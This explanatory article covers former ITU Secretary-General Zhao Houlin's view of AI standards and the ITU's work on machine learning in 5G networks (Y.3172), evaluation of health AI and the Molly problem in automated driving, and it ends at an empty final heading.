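# Zhao Houlin and the ITU's standards work on artificial intelligence

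## Why did Zhao Houlin think technical standards could make AI trustworthy?

Zhao Houlin is a Chinese telecommunications engineer who led the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, from 2015 to 2022. Governments founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. Its members today are states, companies and universities. In *G7 Digital Ministerial Meeting*, Zhao's deputy, Malcolm Johnson (2019), counted 193 governments and some 900 other organizations. Much of their joint work is agreeing on technical standards, which are published specifications for how equipment and software should connect, encode data or perform. In *G7 side event on Digital Technical Standards*, Johnson (2021) said that setting standards had been a core function of the agency since its creation.

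During Zhao's tenure, the ITU extended its standards work to artificial intelligence, with expert groups on machine learning in telecom networks, AI in health and AI in driving. Zhao told governments and companies that standards make technologies work together and help them spread. It is less clear whether he also thought standards make AI trustworthy, because he said a lot about both standards and trust but rarely discussed them together.

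### How the ITU makes a standard

The ITU has three sectors, which deal with radio spectrum, development and standards. The standards sector, ITU-T, calls its standards Recommendations. Work on a new subject often starts in a focus group, which anyone may join free of charge, ITU member or not. Chaesub Lee, who directed the sector's secretariat (the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau) under Zhao, explained the arrangement in ITU News Magazine's *AI for Good* (2020). Focus groups are flexible and typically last a year or two. They do preparatory work for later standards but cannot adopt any themselves. A focus group passes its reports and specifications, known as deliverables, to a study group, the standing body in which ITU members draft Recommendations. The members then approve the text.

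According to slides that Isocore published, the group on machine learning in networks, for example, started in 2017 and by 2019 had submitted three deliverables to Study Group 13, which handles network architecture. The study group "consented" the material as three Recommendations and a supplement, which means it sent the finished drafts out for approval.

An ITU text on the website of eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes the international standards system as voluntary and consensus-based. An ITU standard, called a Recommendation, binds a company only if a state writes it into law or a customer writes it into a contract.

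### What a Secretary-General could do

Zhao had firsthand experience of this system. According to the World Economic Forum's *Zhao Houlin*, he directed the standardization bureau from 1999 to 2006 and was deputy head of the whole agency from 2007 to 2014. The member states elected him Secretary-General in October 2014 and re-elected him in October 2018.

As secretary-general, Zhao was less directly involved in drafting standards than he had been at the bureau. His speeches to the ITU Council, the group of member states that oversees the agency between its main conferences, show some of what the job involved. In *ITU Council 2017*, Zhao (2017) announced a summit on AI, reported savings of 5.2 million Swiss francs and asked governments for more money. He also promised to work with the bureau to carry out what the members had decided at their last standards assembly. In *ITU Council 2019*, Zhao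 (2019) credited the members' 2018 conference with the strategic and financial plans he was working under. He mentioned AI only in passing, once in the name of that year's AI summit and once in a list with 5G and smart cities.

Zhao could convene meetings, promote AI standards, represent the agency and oversee its budget, but he could not write or approve a standard himself. Study groups settled the technical content, and Lee, whom the members had elected separately, ran the office that served those groups. Lee, rather than Zhao, usually explained what ITU standards might do for AI.

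### The AI for Good summit

Zhao's main contribution to AI was bringing people together. In 2017 he told the Council that the ITU needed "to catch up with the industry" on AI, and he used the summit to do so. According to the rough transcript in ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), he recalled in his opening speech that António Guterres, the new UN Secretary-General, had phoned him in early February 2017, talked for about 40 minutes and asked for briefings on AI. Guterres was also considering a special advisory committee on AI, but chose to wait for the summit before going further.

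In 2025, Zhao explicitly presented the summit as a response to Guterres's early emphasis on AI and cybersecurity, China Daily (2025) reported. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2018), a raw transcript of his closing speech a year after the first summit, slightly complicates this account. In it, he dated the first discussions to three years earlier, before Guterres took office. The transcriber may have misheard, since in the same speech Zhao spoke of what "we created one year ago".

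The ITU organized the first AI for Good summit, held in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017, with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions, and 20 other UN agencies, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017). In ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2017*, Zhao described it as a "neutral platform" on which countries and companies could reach a common understanding of what AI can do. The second summit focused on projects, and Zhao announced at its close that it had built support for more than 30. By the third, in May 2019, attendance had grown to more than 2,000 people from over 120 countries, according to ITU's *3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale* (2019). Zhao's successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, opened the July 2026 summit the day after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended in the same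 building, according to her *Together for AI for Good* (2026).

The summit contributes to the ITU's standards work, although it is not a standards meeting and adopts nothing. The ITU's focus group on AI in health grew out of the 2018 summit. This move from open discussion to expert group matters for Zhao's argument because it is the most plausible link between standards and trust.

### The argument, step by step

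Pieced together from Zhao's texts and those of his officials, the case for AI standards runs as follows:

1. Common standards let products from different makers work together.
2. Products that work together can sell in one large market, and scale lowers their cost.
3. Cheaper and compatible products come within reach of poorer countries.
4. Making standards brings governments, companies and researchers together across sectors, and working together builds trust.
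5. So common standards make AI compatible, widely available and trusted.

Zhao often made the point about compatibility himself. In *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, his message for the ITU's annual World Telecommunication and Information Society Day on 17 May, which had standards as its theme that year, Zhao (2019) wrote that ITU standards "ensure interoperability, open up global markets and spur innovation and growth". His examples included watching a video on a smartphone and listening to the radio in a car. He also wrote that AI and 5G, the mobile network technology then arriving, would together support self-driving cars and smarter cities. He had argued similarly at the 2017 summit, where he reminded the audience that video on their phones depended on H.264, a compression standard that the ITU approved in 2003, while he was running the bureau.

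The claim about cost seems to be Johnson's rather than Zhao's. It appears in ITU's *AI for Good* (2019), a first-person article about a meeting of the digital ministers of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, in Paris that May. The article credits ITU standards and spectrum rules with "reduced costs through economies of scale". Johnson addressed the ministers on 15 May, and the article repeats his statement nearly word for word, including that phrase. Zhao came closest to the claim in March 2020, at a symposium on connected cars, where he mentioned scale but not cost. He said that new technologies were transforming transport and that international standardization would be essential to ensure that they "are deployed efficiently and at scale", words that appear in ITU News Magazine's *Technology driving safer transport* (2020).

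The economics of standards are also less straightforward for AI than for telephones. A common specification for a handset lets many factories make it, spreads the cost of design over millions of units and allows buyers to change supplier. Software already costs almost nothing to copy. The expense of an AI system comes mostly from data, computing power and skilled people, and a shared interface reduces those costs only slightly, for instance by saving a hospital or a network operator the work of converting its records.

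Zhao said little about how standards would help poorer countries. In the 2019 message he wrote that standards "are good for developed and developing countries", but he did not explain how developing countries would benefit. He asked governments and companies to back the ITU programme that helps these countries take part in standards work and use the results. He had told the Council in 2017 that more than half the world's population was still offline, and a compatible AI service is of little use to someone without a connection. According to Saez (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence For Good*, he said at the 2018 summit that he hoped AI itself would help by guiding broadband to those who needed it most. Two days later he conceded from the podium that few Africans had come, and that he had promoted the event in Africa too late for experts there to attend.

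The 2019 message on standards does not mention trust. Eleven days after the date it marked, Zhao opened the third summit. In the remarks that the ITU published, he said that the way to AI that people can safely trust was "unprecedented collaboration" among governments, companies, researchers and civil society, but he did not mention standards. He came closer to linking trust and standards in *UN activities on AI report to launch at WTPF-21* (Zhao, 2021), where he wrote that the ITU strives "to build common understanding and trust" around AI in environmental efficiency, health, 5G and driving. That sentence does not use the word "standards" either, but the four fields match four ITU-T focus groups that Lee had described the year before, so it is reasonable to think that Zhao had the standards work in mind.

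If so, he thought trust comes from the process of setting standards, in which people from ministries, hospitals, car makers and telecom companies meet, work out what they need from each other, and agree on something they can all accept.

### Working together and being safe

Even if everything Zhao said about compatibility is true, it doesn't follow that compatible systems deserve trust. Systems are interoperable when each can use what the other sends. Whether a system deserves trust depends on whether its results are accurate, safe and fair in the conditions where it is used. A system can have either quality without the other. For example, a diagnostic program might read images from every make of scanner, because all the makers use the same file format, but miss tumors in patients unlike those in its training data. The shared format would work perfectly and still make the problem worse, because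 it would let more hospitals install the program.

Zhao's favorite examples make it easy to overlook the gap between meeting a standard and doing the job. H.264 specifies exactly how a decoder must turn a stream of bits into pictures, so a test can establish whether a decoder complies, and a viewer will usually notice if it fails. For such a product, meeting the standard is nearly the same as doing the job. But a machine-learning system has no specification of the right answer for each new patient or stretch of road, and its errors can look just like its successes.

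The argument can be repaired. Shared data formats and interfaces allow an outside body to run rival systems on the same test, which helps anyone who wants to know which of them is safe. Many standards also address something other than connection. In the 2020 transport issue of ITU News Magazine, Bilel Jamoussi, who headed the ITU-T department for study groups, pointed to a new standard for securing the software updates that cars receive over the air, which deals directly with a particular danger. Lee went further in *Here's how we can build public trust in self-driving vehicles*, his remarks to a workshop on "a global performance standard for AI on our roads". A performance standard sets out what a system must achieve, so a pass gives the public some reason to rely on the system, provided the test is good and makers agree to take it.

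This is a much better argument for trust than the one from interoperability, but it is Lee's, not Zhao's. In the session on trust at the Paris meeting, even Johnson (2019) listed interoperability and security separately, along with accessibility, as requirements from the design stage. Listing both would be redundant if interoperable products were already secure.

ITU officials also used the word "trust" for several different relationships. When Lee said in ITU's *Setting the standards for autonomous driving* that "we build trust and create communities", he was talking about industries and regulators whose work overlaps and who have to cooperate. The foreword to ITU's 2025 *AI Standards for Global Impact* credits standards with the confidence to keep "innovating, investing, and doing business internationally". Both are valuable, but a regulator can trust a manufacturer, and an investor can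 be confident in its market, while the product keeps making mistakes that its users cannot see. The process Zhao praised can build trust among its participants, but the public has good grounds for trust only if those participants also write a demanding test and somebody applies it.

After Zhao left the ITU, Tomas Lamanauskas, Deputy Secretary-General under Bogdan-Martin, made the full claim that standards both cut costs and make AI reliable. In *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, he calls standards key to lower costs and to the spread of reliable AI, and essential to upholding people's rights. It would be a mistake to assume that Zhao's speeches made the same argument.

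### Collaboration, data and the risks Zhao named

Zhao seldom proposed standards when he spoke about making AI go well. According to the ITU (2017) transcript, he mentioned standardization once in closing the first summit, in a list of topics that also included education, disruption and privacy. He said all participants agreed on the need for a platform where governments and industry could talk. The following year, the theme of the ITU's annual day was AI. In his message, *Enabling the positive use of Artificial Intelligence for All*, Zhao (2018) promised to work with researchers, companies, governments and UN agencies to bring the benefits of AI to all, but he did not mention standards.

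Data came up more often. "Without good data, we cannot have good AI," he told the 2018 summit, and after the 2019 summit ITU published his view that "AI and data need to be a shared resource". He was discussing a plan for an "AI Commons", a pool of datasets, models, test environments and computing resources for projects to use. Zhao wanted it to help useful projects grow. Shared test environments might also help people check whether a system is safe, though he did not make that argument. He also did not say how to reconcile open data with privacy, though he counted risks to privacy among the dangers of AI. Lee did propose a way to connect data with standards. In an interview in ITU News Magazine's *Artificial intelligence for global good* (2018), he predicted that the ITU's main near-term contribution to AI would be in data management, and he wanted the group on networks to define data formats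 and mechanisms to protect security and privacy.

Zhao named more risks of AI over time. His editorial in the same 2018 issue named trust and security, widening inequality and job disruption. At that year's summit he added privacy. In May 2019 he spoke of privacy and trust, job displacement, bias in algorithms, autonomous weapons and social manipulation.

Technical standards can help with some of these problems much more than others. A standard can help protect privacy by prescribing how a system stores medical records, and help address bias by requiring its makers to report error rates separately for men and women. It is hard to see what a standard could do about lost jobs, which raise questions of wages, taxes and retraining. Autonomous weapons are a matter for treaties. UN News' *Artificial intelligence summit focuses on fighting hunger, climate crisis* quotes Guterres' message to the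 same summit, which called for norms and self-regulation standards "alongside legally binding laws and instruments when needed" and gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example. Zhao's published remarks from that day call for collaboration but don't say what the parties should agree to or who will hold them to it.

He made a similar distinction, perhaps unintentionally, in his March 2020 editorial on the connected-car symposium, which refers to the "technical, business and regulatory actions" needed to build public trust in automated vehicles. Standards are among the technical actions, so on this account they are one of several contributions to trust. This claim is more modest and more believable than the one the five-step argument requires.

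### Since leaving office

Zhao returned to the subject on 4 March 2025, at a forum on computing power in Barcelona hosted by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization whose founders include the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. He used the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose recently released model performed at a world-class level for comparatively little money. China Daily reported him as saying that development ethics matter more than technological pathways, and that inclusive value outweighs "sheer computing peaks". He called computing power a public good, asked for more support for small companies and developing regions, and warned that unregulated expansion would waste resources and energy.

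In Barcelona, Zhao raised the same concern for poorer countries as in 2019 but proposed a different way to address it. He wanted research institutions, businesses and governments to remove the barriers around their data and distribute computing resources more efficiently. The newspaper reported no remarks from him on technical standards.

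## What did the ITU standardize for machine learning in telecom networks?

The ITU's standards for machine learning in telecom networks grew out of the Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G. Study Group 13 created it at a meeting in Geneva in November 2017. Its chairman, Slawomir Stanczak, ran the wireless communications department at Germany's Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. Fraunhofer HHI (2017) reported that he was elected unanimously.

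The study group gave the focus group a one-year term and later extended it. According to ITU's *Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G*, the group worked from January 2018 to July 2020 and drafted ten technical specifications. One working group collected use cases, another dealt with data formats and a third designed the architecture.

### Why networks needed a common design

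A mobile network produces a lot of data as it carries calls and other traffic. ITU's *Terms of Reference* for the focus group mention location, movement and calling patterns. A machine-learning model can use such data to predict congestion, find faults or save energy. But operators buy equipment from several makers, and each maker has its own data formats and management software. *Network Control and Management Automation* (Kafle, Hirayama and colleagues, 2021) names the spread of vendor-specific platforms as one reason modern networks are hard to control. A model trained on one maker's base stations may be unable to read measurements from another maker's equipment or send it instructions.

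Vishnu Ram, an independent consultant, was lead editor of the standard that addressed this problem. In slides from November 2019, he listed varied data formats and the need for a common framework among the problems to solve. According to the group's terms of reference, standard interfaces would make systems more reliable, modular and interoperable, which is Zhao's argument applied to machine learning. "Safe and trusted use" was one of the group's ten objectives.

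### The pipeline, node by node

The focus group set out its design in ITU's *Unified architecture for machine learning in 5G and future networks* (2019). Study Group 13 turned it into ITU Recommendation Y.3172, *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (2019). IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G. The study group sent the draft out for approval in March 2019, and it was approved on 22 June. Leo Lehmann, the study group's chair, told ITU that no study group had before approved a focus group's deliverable as a standard while the focus group was still running.

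The design describes a machine-learning application separately from the network underneath it. Every application is a "pipeline" of seven nodes:

- The **source** produces data. It may be a phone, or the part of the network that keeps track of phones.
- The **collector** gathers the data and can tell the source what to measure.
- The **pre-processor** cleans and combines the data so that the model can use them.
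- The **model** makes a prediction or a classification.
- The **policy** node applies the operator's safety rules to the result. A rule might allow major upgrades only at night or when traffic is low.
- The **distributor** works out which parts of the network need the result and sends it to them.
- The **sink** acts on it. A phone, for instance, might change how often it measures the signal.

Each node is a job rather than a machine, so one computer can do several of them, and several computers can share one. Ideally, only the source and the sink have to fit each network's technology, so an operator could replace the model in the middle without changing the equipment at either end.

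A "machine learning function orchestrator" manages the pipeline. It selects a model, sets where each node runs, connects the nodes and monitors the results. Where a node runs depends largely on how soon its output is needed. In the ITU specification, some decisions about radio signals must be made within 50 to 100 microseconds, so the model has to run in or near the radio equipment. Tasks in the core network, which handles connections and routes traffic, allow between 10 milliseconds and a few seconds. A search for gaps in coverage can take hours or days.

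The operator instructs the orchestrator through an "intent", a machine-readable statement of what the operator wants. The intent lists the sources of data, the places to look for models, the sinks and any limits on time or computing power. The orchestrator then translates the request for whatever network it manages, since the intent does not specify which equipment will do the work. Ram told ITU that this would let operators add uses that nobody had yet thought of. However, the focus group left the language for writing intents for further study, so an operator might still have to write the same request differently for each maker's orchestrator.

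The last main component is the sandbox, an isolated environment where the operator trains models and tests their effects before using them on a live network. It can contain real test equipment or a simulator.

### Predicting where a phone will go

The specification's recurring example is predicting how phone users move. Its details are scattered through the document, but they fit together roughly as follows.

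An operator writes an intent to request predictions of users' movements. In it, the operator specifies radio measurements and traffic records as sources, the core function that manages phones' connections as the sink, and a deadline for each prediction. The orchestrator selects a model that suits the data, has it trained in the sandbox and places the nodes. The source can be in the radio unit near the antennas, the collector and pre-processor in a more central unit, and the model in the core network.

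Once the pipeline is live, a base station with several antennas measures how a phone's signal reaches it, which indicates the phone's direction from the station. Another part of the network supplies the user's pattern of data use. The collector gathers both, and can use an existing radio control protocol to set what the phone reports. The pre-processor then matches the two kinds of data, and the model predicts where the phone is heading.

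The policy node checks the resulting instruction against the operator's rules. For instance, it might hold back a change that would affect thousands of phones during the evening peak. If the instruction is acceptable, the distributor passes it to the connection-management function, which adjusts how it registers the phone or keeps it connected. Measurements of the network's performance then go back to the orchestrator and the sandbox. If the predictions get worse, for example because a new road has changed people's routes, the orchestrator can switch to another model.

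### What the later Recommendations added

Y.3173, from 2020, gives operators a scale for how far a network runs itself. It divides the work into five tasks and classifies each by whether people, systems or both carry it out. Kafle writes in *Network control with AI/ML* that the scale was modeled on the one for driving automation from SAE, the automotive engineers' society.

| Level | Carrying out actions | Collecting data | Analysis | Decisions | Translating the operator's demands |
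|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1: assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2: preliminary intelligence | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3: intermediate intelligence | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4: advanced intelligence | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5: full intelligence | System | System | System | System | System |

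Ram expected the scale to help operators compare suppliers and help regulators evaluate networks. It would be a poor guide to quality, though, because it measures only how much of the work is automated. A level 5 network, which needs no human help, could still make bad decisions.

Y.3174, also from 2020, deals with mismatched data formats. Its 56 requirements cover collecting data, processing them and delivering the output. Shared data models describe what the data mean, and "data brokers" pass the data between the network and the pipeline.

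Y.3176 covers marketplaces, which are repositories where operators can find trained models. ITU approved it on 29 September 2020 (ITU, *Machine learning marketplace integration in future networks including IMT-2020*, 2020). Each model comes with a description, which a buyer can use to check whether the model will run. The description includes the model's name, author, version, license, inputs and outputs, and the software environment it needs. The definition doesn't list test results, but it allows for further information.

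The ITU completed two other parts of the design much later. Y.3181, on the sandbox, appeared in September 2022, near the end of Zhao's term. In August 2019, Ram called the orchestrator the "brain" of the system, and a draft was already under way, but the standard came out five years later. ITU's *Architectural framework for machine learning function orchestrator in future networks including IMT-2020* (2024), or Recommendation Y.3187, sets requirements for managing models, data, pipelines and intents.

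### What has to be tested, and who sets the bar

Operators had good reason to want a sandbox. ITU's *Machine learning sandbox for future networks including IMT-2020* (2020), another focus group specification, described them as "apprehensive" about using machine learning directly in live networks. A model can do well on its test data and fail in situations it was not trained or tested on. Some models learn by trying different settings, and on a live network their mistakes affect customers. Models that share radio channels can also work against each other.

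The draft of Y.3181, ITU's *Architectural framework for Machine Learning Sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022), makes the same case and adds that some loss of performance is unavoidable while a model adjusts. The focus group's version requires a sandbox to test several pipelines at once and measure their combined effect on the network. This is a sensible precaution because models that pass testing individually can still cause problems when they run together.

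Y.3172 seems to set no test of a model's accuracy, fairness or explainability. ITU's published table of contents has headings for combining data, deployment, interfaces, declarative specifications, management and security, but none for such a test. The focus group specification on which Y.3172 is based contains 22 requirements. One recommends replacing a model whose performance falls below "a predefined threshold", but gives no value for it. The specification mentions bias once, in a list of things to consider during training.

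ITU's *Serving framework for ML models in future networks including IMT-2020* (2020) is the closest the focus group came to a compulsory test. It requires testing and evaluation in the sandbox before deployment. Its examples of standard error measures include precision (the share of a model's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real events it catches), but it sets no pass mark. The document is informative only, though Study Group 13 later based Recommendation Y.3179 on this work.

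The operator writes the test, runs it and decides what counts as a pass. There is a case for leaving the threshold to operators, because a prediction that is good enough for saving power at night may be useless for keeping an ambulance connected. But a customer or regulator can't tell how good a network's models are from the fact that it follows Y.3172, only that it has a place for testing them.

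The safeguards also protect the network more directly than the people who use it. A model trained on city traffic, for instance, could improve overall performance while serving villagers badly because it mispredicts their movement. A sandbox would reveal this only if the operator compared results for cities and villages. Forecasting more accurately where someone is going also doesn't settle whether the operator should make the forecast. The terms of reference did raise privacy, warning that regulations may forbid learning algorithms to give out personally identifiable information. Study Group 13 took up a related question after the focus group closed. Kafle and colleagues wrote that its group on autonomous networks, created in December 2020, was also looking at accountability for automated decisions that affect customers.

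The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, lists Y.3172 in its Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI. The entry is tagged "system architecture" and "interoperability", which is a fair description of the standard. Nobody had submitted an example of its use to the catalogue.

### Evidence of use

The ITU tried to get engineers to build on the standards through its AI/ML in 5G Challenge, a three-round competition in 2020. In a primer for the event, the ITU encouraged entrants to start from its specifications but allowed them to propose other uses. One entrant, Abhishek Dandekar of the Technical University of Berlin, built a minimal version of the orchestrator that could read an intent, select a model and connect to a marketplace and a network.

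Dandekar (2021), in *Towards autonomic orchestration of machine learning pipelines in future networks*, reported two problems across the competition. Telecom companies were reluctant to share network data, and most entries still needed human experts to decide when and where to deploy them. He proposed giving each organization its own orchestrator and letting the orchestrators exchange intents. In his example, an operator predicts congestion near a factory, and the factory moves its robots' computing tasks off the mobile network before it happens, without either company having to show the other how its systems work. The proposal uses the ITU's design, but Dandekar had not yet finished the testbed he needed to measure its performance.

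In *A Flexible Machine Learning-Aware Architecture for Future WLANs*, Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues (2019) extended the architecture from mobile networks to Wi-Fi, where home routers often have little computing power and no central controller. They valued its flexibility about where each node runs. Ram was one of the co-authors, so the paper is weak evidence of interest from outside the project.

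For commercial mobile networks, the decisions of 3GPP, the industry body that writes the detailed standards for mobile systems, matter more. 3GPP had already introduced a Network Data Analytics Function in Release 15, its first set of 5G standards. The function collects data from across a 5G network and returns predictions to other parts of the network on request. The ITU's 2019 specification shows how a pipeline could run inside this function. Wilhelmi and colleagues considered the two bodies' work complementary.

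According to Kafle's slides, the ITU mainly writes requirements, frameworks and architectures, while 3GPP and others develop the detailed interfaces. Y.3172 is therefore less detailed than H.264, the video standard Zhao liked to cite. It specifies which jobs a system should contain but leaves many of the connections to other standards, so two products could both follow it and still be unable to work together.

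Y.3172 offered a common vocabulary, but it does not seem to have settled which terms 3GPP uses. In papers for the 106th meeting of 3GPP's group on system aspects, companies were still proposing definitions of "ML model". OPPO, NEC and Lenovo took theirs from 3GPP's own documents, and Nokia proposed one for all the working groups to share. *Towards Network Data Analytics in 5G Systems and Beyond* (2025), a survey of more than 70 articles on 3GPP's analytics function, found that researchers had concentrated on a few methods and uses because of the data available to them, and proposed two new uses to encourage adoption.

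There is therefore little public evidence that operators run their networks on the ITU's architecture, and little sign so far that it is shaping AI in 6G. Operators may use parts of it without saying so, since a company can organize its software into these seven jobs without buying anything labeled Y.3172. The ITU is still working on the subject. Its catalogue page lists Y.3172 as in force, alongside a machine learning standardization roadmap and a glossary from November 2025.

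## How did the ITU try to test AI in medicine and in cars?

Y.3172 leaves each network operator to test its own models. Two other ITU focus groups, one on medicine and one on driving, tried to work out how outsiders could judge an AI system. Both belonged to Study Group 16, which handles multimedia. They focused more on what systems do than on how they connect, such as whether a program finds the disease in a scan or how a car behaves when a child is in the road.

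### A secret test for medical AI

The health group began as a proposal at the AI for Good summit in May 2018. According to the ITU's *Onboarding document* for new participants, the ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed on the project that July, and the group first met in September. Study Group 16 set it up as a focus group, and it ran until 30 September 2023.

*Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (Salathé, Wiegand and Wenzel, 2018) sets out the group's founding plan. It treats a diagnostic program as something that turns an input, such as a photograph of a patient's skin, into an output, such as the code for a disease. An examiner can check the output against the right answer without knowing how the program works, so a company can have its program tested and keep its method secret. The plan ruled out standardizing medical algorithms or data formats.

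ITU's *Artificial intelligence for health evaluation considerations* (2023) filled in the details. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A topic group takes on one area of medicine, such as malaria detection or snakebite. Its members, who may include competing companies, define the task and the program's intended use.
2. They agree on measures of success, such as precision and recall.
3. They gather test cases from several places, with correct answers from specialists, and keep them secret. Where possible, they publish other cases for training.
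4. Developers train their programs on public data, their own data or both, and submit the finished programs to a testing platform.
5. The platform runs each program on the secret cases, with no internet connection, and compares its answers with the specialists'.
6. The developers receive their scores. The organizers can rank the programs or set a pass mark.
7. Programs that do well go on to clinical trials and then to monitoring in use. Problems that come up there guide the choice of later test cases.

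The test cases need to be secret because a developer who had them could train a program on them, deliberately or accidentally, which would raise its score without making it any better at medicine. A program that had memorized the diagnoses for 1,000 test X-rays would get all of them right but be useless for the next patient. Publishing the cases without the answers doesn't solve the problem, because the developer could pay doctors for the answers. A developer can also learn about the test cases by adjusting a program, submitting it again and keeping whatever raises the score, so the ITU wanted organizers to be able to limit the number of submissions.

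Some companies did not want to hand over programs that contained trade secrets, so the topic group on symptom checkers decided to leave each program on the company's computer and send it test cases over the internet. The company can then save the cases, so the organizers need new ones for every round and have to test all the competitors at the same time. The ITU also considered sending the programs to hospitals and testing them there. Patient records would stay at the hospitals, but a hospital with access to a program might copy it or tamper with the test.

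Test cases can be secret and still not represent the places where a program will be used. The ITU acknowledged that algorithms often do worse at a new site and that good test data from different places are scarce. A high score on scans from two city hospitals would be a poor guide to how a program would perform in a rural clinic with older equipment.

### What the trial audit found

Members of the group tried out their assessment guidelines on three programs in 2020. In *ML4H Auditing*, Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020) had each developer fill in a questionnaire about the program's purpose and data. The researchers then looked for bias, tried to explain the program's decisions and measured how well it handled damaged inputs.

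The auditors tested one program that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, in photographs of the retina. The share of cases it missed was highest in patients aged 70 or over, possibly because the data included too few of them. Its error rate was about 22% on clean images. When the auditors distorted the images at three levels of severity, the average error rate rose to about 36% with pixelation and about 91% with one common kind of random noise.

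A program for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease used age, sex and the volumes of brain regions. Its developers had not set aside any data for a final test, so the auditors retrained it on 586 people and tested it on another 196. It missed 15% of the Alzheimer's cases from one research dataset and 31% of those from another. These groups were small, but a gap that large is a reason to test the program elsewhere before relying on it.

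The last program classified white blood cells to help diagnose leukemia. The auditors altered 73 images in 16 ways, and most of its predictions held up. They could not check it for bias, because the images came without information about the patients.

The audit's most useful findings came from asking what the programs were for, and a ranking by accuracy alone would not have revealed them. The retinopathy developers wanted to detect the disease early, but their program had learned only to separate healthy eyes from diseased ones. The Alzheimer's developers had left out 1,472 of the 2,254 people in their two shared datasets because they had mild cognitive impairment or some other status. This excluded many of the patients a doctor would find hardest to classify, and the developers had not mentioned it in the questionnaire.

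However, the developers supplied the test data along with the programs, so the audit did not try out the group's central idea of withholding test data from developers. Oala and colleagues also did not analyze how well the programs would generalize. The group planned a second round of audits from September 2021.

### From focus group to Global Initiative

The health group finished 36 deliverables, fewer than it had planned, and sent them to Study Group 16 as material for standards. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, the group's final report, notes that WHO also published several of the deliverables. The best-known is WHO's guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health, which Fraunhofer HHI (2021) described as the result of 18 months of deliberation among experts and health ministries. It is not clear whether any deliverable has become an ITU Recommendation.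 The one on evaluation is informative only.

The testing platform did not get far either. More than 40 developers, regulators and medical professionals worked on it, with money from the Swiss foundation Fondation Botnar. Topic groups on symptoms, falls and neurology helped improve it. But ITU still called it a "proof-of-concept" in the final report, which suggests it never came into regular use.

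The technology also changed. Large language models became popular when the group was about to close, and ITU concedes that the group did not address them. Other organizations now test them. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) examined 388 medical benchmarks and kept four, partly because leading models' scores on some of the others were too close to tell the models apart. It added its own private benchmark of 312 diagnostic cases. Across the five benchmarks, 22 models scored between 17.5 and 49.1 out of 100. However, the private cases come from case records in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a model may have been trained on the originals.

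The ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched a successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, in July 2023. It met in Singapore in March 2025. In WHO's *Global call for AI for health case studies*, the three agencies asked for examples of AI in real health settings ahead of a third meeting, planned for Hangzhou in September 2026. They also presented joint guidelines at a recent AI for Good summit. The guidelines are non-binding and deal largely with intellectual property, according to Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. They recommend, for example, that developers charge poorer health systems less.

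WHO still lists benchmarking among the initiative's activities, including for tools that detect tuberculosis. But the initiative's most visible recent work is about getting AI into use, and the independent testing service that the focus group designed does not seem to be part of the initiative yet.

### The Molly problem

Study Group 16 approved the driving group in October 2019. Bryn Balcombe of ADA Innovation Lab, a British company, chaired it. According to ITU's *Focus Group on AI for autonomous and assisted driving (FG-AI4AD)*, the group aimed for international agreement on "a minimal performance threshold" for AI drivers, which should do at least as well as a competent and careful human. It closed on 29 September 2022 after producing three reports.

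A driving system is harder to test than a program that reads scans. The program's output doesn't change the scan, but people nearby react when a car brakes or turns, so a fixed set of cases with correct answers is not enough to test a driving system. The group wanted to test these systems in simulators and real vehicles, then monitor them continually on the road.

To find out what the monitoring should record, the group used a thought experiment from ADA Innovation Lab and the Technical University of Munich. ITU's *"The Molly Problem" at a glance* describes a young girl, Molly, who is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her. There are no witnesses, and the question is what should happen next.

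The Molly problem was meant as an alternative to the trolley problem, in which someone has to choose who will die in an unavoidable accident. It concerns what the car should do after a collision, rather than whom it should have hit, and what it should be able to report, since its records may be the only account of what happened.

The group put 16 questions to the public between 11 and 20 October 2020. These are some of the results from ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), the group's report on test sites:

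| Would you expect the software to... | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| be aware of the collision? | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| stop at the site? | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| alert the emergency services? | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| recall when it identified the risk? | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| recall whether it detected Molly as a human? | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| recall what it did to reduce the harm? | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| recall similar details of near misses? | 88% | 5% | 7% |

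A smaller share of respondents, 72%, expected a ban on software that could not recall such things, and 15% were unsure.

These figures are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. The ITU invited anyone to take the survey online, so people interested in self-driving cars probably answered more often than others. The table of results does not give the number of respondents. The questions also didn't mention costs, and almost anyone would want a car to remember hitting a child if this cost nothing.

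A separate academic survey did cover cost. Balcombe and two researchers from the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt, Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl, summarize it in ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), the group's report on ethics and law. The survey was about cars that call the police, stop and record the scene. Most participants believed that self-driving cars would do these things, although no rule necessarily required it. They judged an accident morally worse if the car could not do them, even when this made no difference to the victim. They said they would pay for the technology, but their willingness to pay was much weaker than their wish to use cars that had it. The researchers took this gap as a sign that the market alone might not provide what people wanted and that regulation might be necessary.

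### From questions to a data protocol

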